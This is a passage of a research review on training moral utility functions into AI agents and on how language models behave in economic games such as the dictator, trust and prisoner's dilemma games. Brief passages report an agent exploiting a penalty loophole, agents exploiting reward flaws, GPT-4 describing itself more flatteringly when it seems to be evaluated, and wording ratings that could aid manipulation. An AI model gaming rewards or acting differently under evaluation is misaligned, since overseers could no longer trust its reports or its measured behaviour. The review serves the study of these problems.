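An agent with the utilitarian reward does better by cooperating in any round, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner can therefore score 5 points every round and leave it with none. An agent with the equality reward defects against a selfish partner, since that makes their payoffs equal. But two such agents could defect against each other forever and each receive the full reward.

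A deontological reward might penalize an agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the last round and give zero for everything else. An agent trained on this reward learns to avoid defecting against cooperators. When its partner has just defected, both of its actions earn zero, so its choice depends on chance in training unless the designer adds another reward term.

Tennant and her co-authors later applied moral rewards to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. The model reads the state of a game as text, answers with an action and receives a reward for it. An and Du (2026) write in *MoralReason* that the trained model carried its moral framework over to other games, but they are not fully persuaded by this result because those games resembled the one used in training.

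### GPT-4o before training

Lu and colleagues instead worked out the best answers under a utility function and trained a language model to imitate them. They first tested GPT-4o without this training on the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had given to people. They ran 50 sessions, with each game in a separate conversation. As in the original experiment, the model had to state its plans and expectations, and its answer could have no more than 20 characters.

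GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of the prisoner's dilemmas and gave money back in 95% of the trust games, compared with 30% and 33% for people. People responded to the payoffs, and their rate of first-mover cooperation ranged from 18% to 43% across the six prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-4o's ranged from 94% to 100%. GPT-4o had little room to cooperate more when the payoffs improved, but it didn't cooperate much less when they got worse.

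When Lu and colleagues fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's formula to these choices, they got a β, the weight on aversion to being ahead, of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. In one of the games, defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 90 and the partner 10, while cooperating gives both players 45. A β of 0.61 subtracts 0.61 × 80 = 48.8 from the defector's utility, leaving 41.2, so cooperating is better. With the human β, defecting is still worth 70.8. The Kantian weight κ was only 0.05, so by this measure GPT-4o's cooperation came from aversion to being ahead and not from weight on what would happen if everyone did the same.

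This only summarizes the model's answers, as Lu and colleagues stress, and it depends on how the instructions are worded. In the main test, GPT-4o cooperated only 2% of the time after its partner had defected. With the exact instructions that van Leeuwen and Alger had given people, it did so 95% of the time. A dislike of being ahead can't explain cooperating with someone who has just defected, because cooperating then leaves the model far behind. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, which seems too generous.

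The model's predictions about other players didn't match its own behaviour either. It almost always cooperated, but predicted that only 53% of other players would open with cooperation. People's predictions were much closer to their own behaviour.

Without any extra training, OpenAI's small reasoning models behaved in almost the opposite way, close to the textbook selfish player. o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated on the first move 1% and 2% of the time, almost never invested in the trust game, and accepted every unequal offer in the ultimatum game. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but a designer can't assume that a model starts out kind.

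Telling a model what to care about is easier than training it. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested. It still cooperated every time the other player had cooperated, although defecting had a higher payoff. It now also cooperated after 34% of defections, which is worse for a selfish player than its earlier behaviour. The test may be a little unfair to prompting, since the prompt contained no formula and a 20-character answer leaves no room for a calculation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) points to a similar weakness in repeated games, where language-model agents often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even with an explicit moral context.

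### Four hundred worked answers

To train the model, Lu and colleagues wrote 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with solutions for each of two agents. The self-interested agent maximises its own expected points. The moral agent is a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5, so it gives equal weight to its own points and to what it would get if everyone used its plan. Both agents assume that other players cooperate at the rates people did in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, which were 33% for first movers, 28% for second movers after cooperation and 11% for second movers after defection.

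In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81, mutual defection gives each 38, and if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The worked answer for the self-interested agent follows.

1. As second mover, it compares 90 with 81 after cooperation and 38 with 34 after defection. It defects both times.
2. As first mover, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating.
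3. It expects 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it opens with cooperation.

The moral agent differs in that it cooperates with a partner who has cooperated. Defecting would earn it 9 more points, but it has only a 50% chance of moving second and a 33% chance of meeting a cooperator, so the expected gain is about 1.5. If everyone defected in that position, players would average (90 + 34)/2 = 62 over the two roles instead of 81. With equal weights, this loss of 19 on the universal test outweighs the gain of 1.5.

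For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs where the target agent's best plan differed from those of other types, such as altruists and people who dislike inequality. This is a sensible way to teach a specific motive. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set through OpenAI's service and gave the two resulting agents the original 18 games.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
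|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with cooperation | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Gives money back | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training clearly changed how the second mover played in the prisoner's dilemma. The self-interested agent always defected when the first mover cooperated, as its utility function requires. The fitted weights also moved, though not always towards their targets.

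| | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Its target | Moral agent | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| κ (Kantian concern) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

The moral agent's κ was fairly close to 0.5 after training, which is impressive for 400 examples. But the agent kept most of GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead, which was not part of the utility function it was trained on. The self-interested agent's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17 when it should have fallen to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that the data may not be enough to estimate κ precisely when an agent expects others to act as it does, or that the training set was too small.

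The self-interested agent also opened with cooperation every time, which was usually a mistake. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, cooperating would earn 27.5 points and defecting about 50, based on the agent's own stated expectations. Even with the expectations used in training, opening with cooperation is best in only one of the six test games. Lu and colleagues think the cause was their filter, which let through many examples in which a selfish player should open with cooperation.

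### Trust and ultimatum games

The training examples contained only prisoner's dilemmas, so the trust and ultimatum games test whether the motive carries over to other games. The self-interested agent's motive mostly didn't carry over. A selfish trustee should keep everything, but this agent gave money back 55% of the time. In one game it did so in 82% of sessions, giving up 40 points.

The trained agents followed their utility functions less closely in the ultimatum game. In the least generous version, the responder gets 15 points by accepting and 10 by refusing. The self-interested agent always refused and the moral agent refused 98% of the time, while 81% of people accepted. Both utility functions favor accepting. A selfish player prefers 15 points to 10. A Kantian who always proposes equal splits would never see an unequal offer if everyone acted as she does, so the universal test doesn't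 favor either answer, and the selfish part of her utility function favors accepting. Untrained GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, which was closer to both formulas than either trained agent.

In all 18 games, the self-interested agent opened by cooperating, investing or offering an equal split. Lu and colleagues code each of these moves as 1, and the worked answer above ends with the code 1|0|0. A habit of starting the answer with 1 would produce the same opening moves, but it wouldn't explain why the agent accepted generous offers and refused stingy ones.

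A second version, without cues about the agent's identity, did better in some cases. Its self-interested agent gave money back only 9% of the time in the trust game, down from 55% in the first version. That is a large drop, although Lu and colleagues conclude that identity cues matter little.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the agents questions about self-driving cars from the 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. GPT-4o and both trained agents said every time that the moral choice was for a car to kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, so this question showed no difference between them.

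A second question asked how likely the agent was to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The agent had to imagine itself in the car with either a family member or a coworker.

| Willingness to buy, out of 100 | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving car, with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Life-saving car, with a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
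| Passenger-protecting car, with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Passenger-protecting car, with a coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

According to Lu and colleagues, the self-interested agent responds to its personal stakes, while the moral agent treats everyone alike. The first claim is hard to accept because the agent is a passenger in both cases and would die in both, so if it cared only about itself, it should want the protective car whoever sat beside it. Yet it had almost no interest in that car. People ordinarily care more about family than about coworkers, but nothing in this agent's utility function explains why it would. The moral agent's consistent answers fit its utility function better, but GPT-4o's answers were nearly as consistent before training.

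In the last application, two agents sold similar products and set prices for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two selfish firms that thought only about the current round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. Lu and colleagues used one prompt that stressed long-run profit and another that encouraged undercutting. They paired each agent with a copy of itself, ran each pairing three times and averaged the last 20 rounds.

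| | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stressing long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Prompt encouraging undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Under the second prompt, the self-interested agent charged almost exactly the price that economic theory predicts. The moral agent charged the least under both prompts, and Lu and colleagues say its price, which was below 1.47, is consistent with Kantian preferences.

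But the *homo moralis* formula predicts higher prices. It counts only the firm's own profit, not the customers' interests, and if both firms charge the same price, that profit is greatest at 1.93. With κ = 0.5, two such firms would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the selfish price. Low prices may be good for customers, but the agent didn't get them from the utility function in its training data. Perhaps the model associates being moral with being fair to customers, or perhaps the result is chance, since there were only three runs. A designer who wants low prices should include what customers pay in the utility function.

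Lu and colleagues also checked for side effects. Accuracy on short factual questions barely changed (0.36 before training and 0.37 after), but the model became much more resistant to prompts designed to get round safety rules. It isn't obvious why solving prisoner's dilemmas should have that effect. Training another copy of the model on 400 morally neutral problems would show whether the moral content contributed to the improvement.

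### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

An and Du wanted a model to apply a moral theory to situations outside economic games. They took 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two possible actions, and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 which action a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. One dilemma is about a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will. In Claude's answers, the utilitarian would kill him and the other two would refuse.

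They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, separately on each theory. The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that came from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. This bonus can't make a wrong action score higher than a right one, because a wrong action with the full bonus scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a right action with no bonus scores 3. But it rewards vocabulary whether or not the reasoning is good.

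Training used 119 dilemmas on which the three theories disagreed, and the test used 50 others. The score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then fell with further training. Training on virtue ethics lowered its score, which started at 0.586. An and Du suspect that there was little to gain because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics.

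An and Du calculate these scores by working out how often the model picks each theory's action, then applying a formula that exaggerates the differences and makes the three scores add up to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the formula exaggerates. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that agreed with the utilitarian 60% of the time and with each of the others 30% of the time would score 0.91 for utilitarianism. An and Du also report the best score reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look somewhat better than a fresh test would.

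The model changed its answers to dilemmas it had not trained on, so it did more than memorise 119 answers. But the new dilemmas came from the same collection, and Claude supplied the correct answers to both sets. The model learned Claude's version of utilitarianism. Many utilitarians would reject that version's verdict on the soldier, for instance because everyone is safer if armies spare the wounded.

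### Ranked norms in a single number

Neither language-model study settles what an agent should do when one duty matters more than another. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone intervenes. A designer ranks the norms, and the program converts the ranking into weights large enough that even a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs any change in the norms below it.

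In one world, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die, or push one person in front of the trolley. When there are two norms, the higher one gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The table shows the resulting scores out of 1.

| Action | Deaths | Score if "do not harm anyone personally" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
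|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

This is a practical version of putting duty before everything else. It works because the program ignores differences of less than 0.01 on the higher norm, which avoids the problem of the witness who could disclose any fraction of the truth. The drawback is that a learning agent can easily miss an incentive as small as the 0.002 that saving two lives adds in the first column of scores. Letting five people die still scores 0.995, which looks almost perfect.

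Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training agents on four such rankings in 14 test settings. The simplest was to subtract a weighted moral cost from the reward for reaching a goal:

reward = task reward − λ · moral cost

This agent did best in all 14 settings, with scores between 0.786 and 0.996. An algorithm that maximised the task reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit scored between 0.470 and 0.906. An agent that received only the task reward scored between 0.019 and 0.520. In one setting, however, an agent that acted at random scored 0.955, so a high score doesn't always require much moral skill.

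The details of the penalty can create loopholes. The agent is penalized for breaking a rule such as "do not push" only the first time in each episode. After pushing one person, the agent can therefore push another with no further penalty for breaking that rule, although any further deaths still count. Penalizing only the first violation keeps the penalty from growing at every step, but few people would accept it as a principle.

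### Objections to a single reward

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to reducing many moral considerations to one number. They argue that a single reward hides how the designer traded one value against another, and that agents learn to exploit its flaws, as the agent that kept giving and taking back $5 would. Different values also lack a common scale, so the result may depend on arbitrary choices of units. They also object to fixed rules, because these cope badly with unforeseen situations.

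They would rather train dispositions, meaning habits that last when the agent's incentives or partners change. An agent might learn from imperfect human examples, keep separate scores for safety, fairness and other values, and stay close to a model of virtuous behaviour. They also suggest giving a few absolute prohibitions priority over everything else.

MoralityGym's results partly address Ghasemi and Crowley's worry, since the agent with a single combined reward followed the ranked norms best. But MoralityGym's designers knew every relevant norm in advance and had decided how to rank them. Ghasemi and Crowley are more worried about cases where designers don't know all the norms and haven't decided how to rank them.

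A designer who scores efficiency and honesty separately still has to trade one against the other. Suppose one policy scores 10 for efficiency and 2 for honesty, another scores 6 for each, and a third scores 5 for each. She can discard the third, which is worse than the second on both counts. To choose between the other two, she has to decide how much honesty is worth relative to efficiency, just as she would when writing a single reward. Separate scores let her and anyone who checks her work see what she is giving up. That seems useful, but she could get most of the same benefit by recording the parts of a combined reward separately.

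One method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend still gives the agent a single reward, equal to its task reward minus λ times its distance from the model of virtuous behaviour. They acknowledge this difficulty and ask whether any of their methods can avoid reducing to one reward. If none can, they say, the problem may be reinforcement learning itself.

### A preference or a pattern of answers

Their proposal to change an agent's incentives and see what lasts is useful whether or not the objection holds. After training, an agent usually receives no more rewards but keeps the internal changes that led it to give the right answers. Those changes may not amount to the designer's utility function. An agent that learned to compare its own points with the universal test could do as well on most training examples as one that learned to "cooperate unless the payoffs look odd".

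Two of the prisoner's dilemmas used by Lu and colleagues help separate these possibilities. In the first, the payoffs are 90, 45, 15 and 10. If everyone returned cooperation, each player would average 45. If everyone betrayed cooperators, each would average 50, because players would get 90 half the time and 10 the other half. The universal test and self-interest therefore both favour betrayal. The moral agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, compared with every time in the other five.

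In this game, the version without identity cues always opened by defecting, always defected after the other player cooperated, and always cooperated after the other player defected. With κ = 0.5 and the expectations used in training, this is the best plan under the formula, though only by a tiny margin. A general habit of being nice would not produce it, so the model had evidently learned something quite specific from the worked answers.

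The second game raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 55 and for mutual defection to 20. The universal test now favours returning cooperation by 5 points. But the moral agent said it expected 90% of its partners to open with cooperation, so betraying them would gain it 0.5 × 0.9 × 35, or nearly 16 points on average. An agent with κ = 0.5 should therefore betray, yet this one cooperated every time, which would make sense only if κ were above about 0.76. With the lower expectations used in training, the two incentives are almost equal, and betrayal is still slightly better.

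The moral agent seems to have learned to identify which plan would be best if everyone followed it (the universal test), but not to weigh that against its own interest. If so, its fitted κ of 0.41 is misleading, because it suggests a steady trade-off that the agent doesn't make. The refusals in the ultimatum game suggest that even the universal test didn't carry over well to a new game.

A firm that wants a program to return cooperation in one kind of contract may not care whether the program has learned a utility function or only a pattern of answers. The difference matters more when the stakes grow or the situation changes, because a utility function determines what the agent will do when the payoffs change, and a habit may not. An experimenter could test for a utility function by choosing payoffs just above and just below the point where the formula predicts a switch from one action to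 the other, and by telling the agent in advance how likely its partner is to cooperate. An agent that had learned κ = 0.5 would switch at that point, even in games it had never seen and whatever names the experimenter gave the actions.

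## Tests of language models: predicting and reproducing human selflessness

A language model can forecast how much people will give in the dictator game, or it can play the game in a person's place. A charity planning an appeal needs the forecast, whereas a researcher who wants to replace paid participants needs a model that acts as people do. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. For example, if people gave 30% of their money on average, a model that predicted this but always gave half when it played would forecast accurately without reproducing their behaviour.

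### GPT-4's forecasts for 108 experiments

Capraro and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could forecast people's choices in 108 dictator-game experiments from 38 articles covering 12 countries. They gave it the instructions for each experiment, asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country concerned, and had it estimate how many would make each choice.

In one reply about a $10 game, GPT-4 estimated that of 1,000 Americans, 200 would keep everything, 300 would give some money but less than half, 350 would split it evenly, 100 would give more than half and 50 would give it all. The researchers spread each group evenly over the dollar amounts in its range, so the 300 became 75 people each at $1, $2, $3 and $4. The average gift in this forecast is 37.5% of the $10.

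In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of them. For 41 games, the researchers could also compare the full range of choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 predicted the peaks in the right places but got their heights wrong. It predicted too many people giving everything, which adds about 13 points to the predicted average, more than the whole error in that average. Some of this surplus may come from the way the researchers recorded the answers. If GPT-4 predicted that 300 people would give half or more, spreading them evenly across that range would put their average gift at 75%, although most real people in that group give exactly half. How much this matters depends on how often GPT-4 grouped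 choices in this way.

GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people give when they can also take. Its forecast for the share giving anything fell from 77.4% in the standard games to 55.5% in the eight games with a taking option. But it still predicted an average gift of 17.6%, when the real dictators took 16.7% on average. In the six games that differed by one verb, it correctly predicted the most generosity for "steal". However, it predicted that 55% would let the stranger have the money under "steal" and 36.8% under "boost", when only 29% and 5% did.

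Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct these forecasts, because the error varied from about 12 percentage points in the standard games to 26 for "steal", 32 for "boost" and 34 when taking was possible. GPT-4 was better at predicting which version of a game would produce more giving than how much giving there would be. These forecasts might be good enough for a charity choosing between two appeals, but not for one drawing up a budget.

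Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism could come from the text GPT-4 learned from, or from the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. The researchers couldn't tell which. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did worse than GPT-4 and often misread the question altogether.

All three chatbots are now old, but the optimism didn't end with GPT-4. The later GPT-4o also expected too much cooperation from other players in the prisoner's dilemmas that Lu and colleagues gave it, though one later model in a different game is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, reach a more favourable conclusion about cooperation. Cooperation is a less direct test of whether a model understands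 selflessness, because a player's choice also depends on what she expects from her partner. A model could overestimate people's kindness, underestimate their trust in each other, and still predict the right rate of cooperation.

### Ratings from a language model

A model that is too optimistic could still supply good ratings for a moral utility function, because only the differences between ratings affect a choice. Suppose people rate keeping the money at −0.6 and giving half at 0.8, while a model rates them at −0.5 and 0.9. The gap is 1.4 in both cases, so Capraro and Perc's formula gives the same prediction. If the model doubled every gap, the fitted moral weight μ would be half as large and the predictions would not change. Errors distort the predictions when they change with the wording, as GPT-4's did for "boost".

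In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro and colleagues used such ratings to measure how much better the generous options sound than the selfish one. The measure ignores the option of giving everything whenever giving half sounds at least as good, because a player who cares only about money and sentiment would then never give everything. This simplification is reasonable, but about one person in twelve does give everything, and the simple version of the theory cannot explain that choice when an even split sounds better.

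Generosity rose with this measure across the 61 sets of instructions. The researchers fitted a separate line to each article's experiments and then pooled the slopes, to keep differences between countries and groups of participants from distorting the result. They needed at least three experiments per article, because a line through two points always fits perfectly and leaves no way to estimate the error. Articles had an average of only five experiments, so each slope must be rough, and the pooled result is more trustworthy than any one of them.

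Even the pooled slope shows only that the scores and the choices tend to move together, not how closely a forecast for a new experiment would match what people do. At a slope of 0.08, the scores for "steal" and "boost" would have to differ by 3 points, a large gap on a scale from 1 to 7, to account for the 24-percentage-point difference in behaviour. A more direct test would compare how well GPT-4's ratings and people's ratings of the same actions predict choices in new experiments. Capraro and Vanzo already collected people's ratings for the six verbs.

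Capraro and colleagues cite a study by Scigała and colleagues in which researchers got people with high scores for honesty and humility to accept a bribe by calling it a "cooperation act". A rating that rose with the pleasant name would help to predict this behaviour, but it would be a poor guide to whether anyone should take the bribe. Capraro and colleagues suggest scoring moral content separately from emotion, for example by how far a text appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. This might help, though a briber can call a bribe loyalty as easily as cooperation.

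Reliable ratings of wording would also be useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people. When Capraro and colleagues let the recipients in a dictator game choose which instructions the dictators would read, many chose the version likely to earn them more. A chatbot with such ratings could help a fundraiser or a swindler pick the wording likely to bring in more money.

### How models divide the money

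When language models play the dictator themselves, many give more than people do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four families of models and found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away significantly more than people. But as responders in the ultimatum game, all the models except DeepSeek were willing to accept less than people were. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found a similar pattern by fitting Fehr and Schmidt's formula to 56 versions of the ultimatum game, with 100 answers to each. The models were more averse to being ahead than people are, and less averse to being behind. This combination suggests that the models are more obliging than fair-minded, since a player who cares about equality should also object to getting less than the other player.

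The models also differ from one another. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten with different amounts of money. Four were always more generous than people, two were always less generous, and whether the other four were more or less generous depended on the stakes. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five either ignored the threat of a refusal or already gave so much that they didn't need to offer more.

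In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied models that anyone can download, most of them small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Most split the money nearly equally, and their fitted dislike of inequality (β) was stronger than in typical experiments on people. In a plain $10 game, however, every β above 0.5 leads to the same even split, so a model that always splits evenly might have a stronger dislike of inequality than people, or it might just be less erratic. Cook and colleagues used a statistical model designed to separate these possibilities.

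The apparent fairness depended on how the decision was described. When Cook and colleagues presented it as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources, the models kept more. Telling a model to answer as a person with certain demographic or social characteristics had less effect. Assigned personality traits had a large effect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that the assigned level of agreeableness changed cooperation more than any other trait did. Older models became easier to exploit when they cooperated more, while newer ones were more selective about whom they cooperated with.

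Some effects of induced emotion on language models resemble those in people. Sad people tend to divide money more fairly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that inducing sadness also made Qwen3-4B, which reasons in writing before it answers, give more in a one-shot dictator game. They induced emotions either by describing them in the prompt or by directly altering the model's internal activity.

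Prompting tends to make the model reason about the emotion. In one example, the model works out that a gamble has the higher expected value, then turns it down because the user wants it to show fear. The same could happen with sadness and giving, and the extra generosity would then show that the model knows how sad people are supposed to behave. Prompts also tended to exaggerate the effects of emotion. A model told to be mildly afraid never gambled, whereas frightened people only gamble less. Changing the model's internal activity produced smaller and less reliable shifts, but in the experiments on risk they looked more like those in people.

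### Changing the giving from inside

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for something inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, that produces generous answers, and tried to change it. They told the model to divide $100 as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and kept every other word the same. It gave away 49.1% on average as a generous decision maker, 22.1% as a selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt included neither word. Its ordinary behaviour was therefore already close to its generous behaviour.

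As the model reads a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers that mixes many signals. Zhang and colleagues separated the signals with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" from a very large stock. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as the idea of splitting a thing in half. The researchers compared the model's activity under the two prompts and looked for features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts, which varied the amount of money and the wording. They kept the 2,048 features with the strongest differences, or 0.024% of the total.

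To test whether the features that differ between the prompts influence the answer, Zhang and colleagues kept the "generous" prompt but set some of these features to their values under the "selfish" prompt. The largest effect came from 328 features that tended to be active in tasks needing several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. Swapping their values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, or about 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Swapping 327 features linked to quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, cut it by 1.0 point, and swapping a random set of features cut it by 0.6 points.

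They then combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add or subtract when the prompt contained neither word. Adding it moved the model towards an even split, and subtracting it towards giving nothing. The adjustment also worked in games they had not used to find the features. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% with the adjustment added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

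This is good evidence that the features affect the answers, but weaker evidence that they represent altruism. An investor may send money in the hope of a profit, so sending more isn't necessarily kind. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder, and a responder who refuses more offers leaves the proposer with less money. "Fairness" seems a better name than "altruism" for something that has both effects.

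The features might also represent something simpler. In each of these games, the model answered with a number, and a larger number was always more generous or fairness-minded. Some features promoted words such as "split", "50" and "middle", and others promoted "zero", so the adjustment could be pushing the answer towards the middle or bottom of the range.

Zhang and colleagues checked that the adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which is probably harder to change than a free choice between 0 and 100. A more informative test would be to ask the model how much money to keep. If the adjustment represents altruism, it should make that number smaller.

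They also tentatively suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding something like guilt than with seeking satisfaction. Of the features that promoted emotional words, 89.9% promoted negative ones such as "hate" and "sad". But their results count against this idea, because changing the emotional features had little effect on giving, while changing the features linked to self-interest and fairness had a large effect.

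### Are the choices consistent enough?

Before fitting a utility function to a model, a researcher should check that the model has fairly stable preferences. Tak and colleagues tested several models on the four conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One condition, independence, requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after both are mixed in the same way with a third. Models that reasoned in writing before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without such reasoning in economic games is "fundamentally ungrounded", because these models often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

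That judgment would cover Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several of the models in Cook and colleagues' study, but it may be too severe for the dictator game. Independence concerns gambles, and the dictator's division of the money involves no chance. A model could violate independence and still have a stable ranking of the possible gifts. The worry about transitivity is more serious, because statistical models that allow for random choices will produce an estimate of β even for a player with no stable ranking.

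Consistency also depends on the task. In Cook and colleagues' job search task, where an applicant accepts or rejects a series of wage offers, the models' choices were harder to reconcile with stable preferences than their choices in the simple games. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee humanlike preferences either. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, which is the opposite of what people usually do. They suggest that training the model to be helpful may have taught it to charge low prices.

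Mazeika and colleagues make the most ambitious claims for consistency in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeat this method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their outcomes were policies or the saving of lives among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

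These models have stable rankings, at least when the question always takes the same form. Some of these rankings, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, are ones nobody would have chosen on purpose. But the currency exchange shows that a model's choices can change with the form of the question, so a utility function fitted to one description may not fit another.

### Familiar games and imaginary money

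A model may recognize the experiment. Cook and colleagues found references to economic theory and famous results in the written reasoning of their newer models, and they warn that such a model may act more like an economics student than a participant. This could bias the results toward selfishness if the model repeats the textbook answer, which is to keep everything, or toward sharing if it repeats what participants did in published experiments.

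GPT-4 does not seem to have made its forecasts simply by recalling published results. Capraro and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between articles published before and after 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Its forecasts were also 12 points too high on average, which would not have happened if it had simply memorized the results. It could still have learned general lessons from the literature, for example that people give less when they can also take.

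Disguising the game makes it harder to recognize, but it can also remove the moral question. A person who thinks she is exchanging currency has no reason to give any of it away, so if a model keeps more in this version, that isn't necessarily evidence of hidden selfishness. Gui and Toubia, whom Cook and colleagues cite, recommend instead telling the model exactly how the versions of an experiment differ. That may make its answers more consistent, but it would also reveal what the experimenter is looking for, which researchers try hard to hide from human participants.

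Small changes in wording can affect models' choices even when the game is undisguised. Zhang and colleagues cite *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) among studies in which models' choices varied substantially with the prompt or the task's structure. A percentage for how much GPT gives is therefore incomplete without the exact instructions.

Averages can also mislead. In the 41 games with full results, about a third of people gave nothing and a quarter gave half. A model that gave 30% every time would match the human average almost exactly, but hardly anyone behaves that way. Even if a model's answers varied as much as people's, they would vary partly for a different reason. People vary mostly because of lasting differences in what they want, so a selfish person will probably be selfish again tomorrow. Repeated answers from one model vary partly because the program picks its words at random, to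 a degree that researchers can adjust, so its next answer may fall anywhere in its range.

*Outraged AI* compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where an observer can pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. In both groups, unfairness led to self-reported negative emotion and then to punishment. But the models gave more weight to emotion than to cost, and their punishment was almost all-or-none.

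One possible reason that cost matters less to a model is that the cost is imaginary. A language model told that it has $100 loses nothing by giving the money away. Chen and Schonger found that people gave more when their choice was less likely to take effect, and an imaginary gift never takes effect. When giving costs nothing, a player in Capraro and Perc's formula who thinks giving is right will give if her μ is above zero, however small it is. Generosity in such a game may show that a model ranks giving above keeping, but it can't show how much the model would sacrifice to give.

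### Generous answers and selfless motives

"Selfless" has so far meant giving up money for someone else. A model that receives no money can't be selfless or selfish in that sense in these games, though it can produce the answer that a selfless person might give.

Developers train language models on ratings from people, and people like answers that sound fair and considerate, so a model is likely to say it would share money with a stranger whatever is going on inside it. Cook and colleagues cite a study by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described its personality more flatteringly when the context suggested that someone was evaluating it. A question about sharing money might well have the same effect. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* also suggests that safety training may explain why the models in its games didn't clearly exploit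 their partners.

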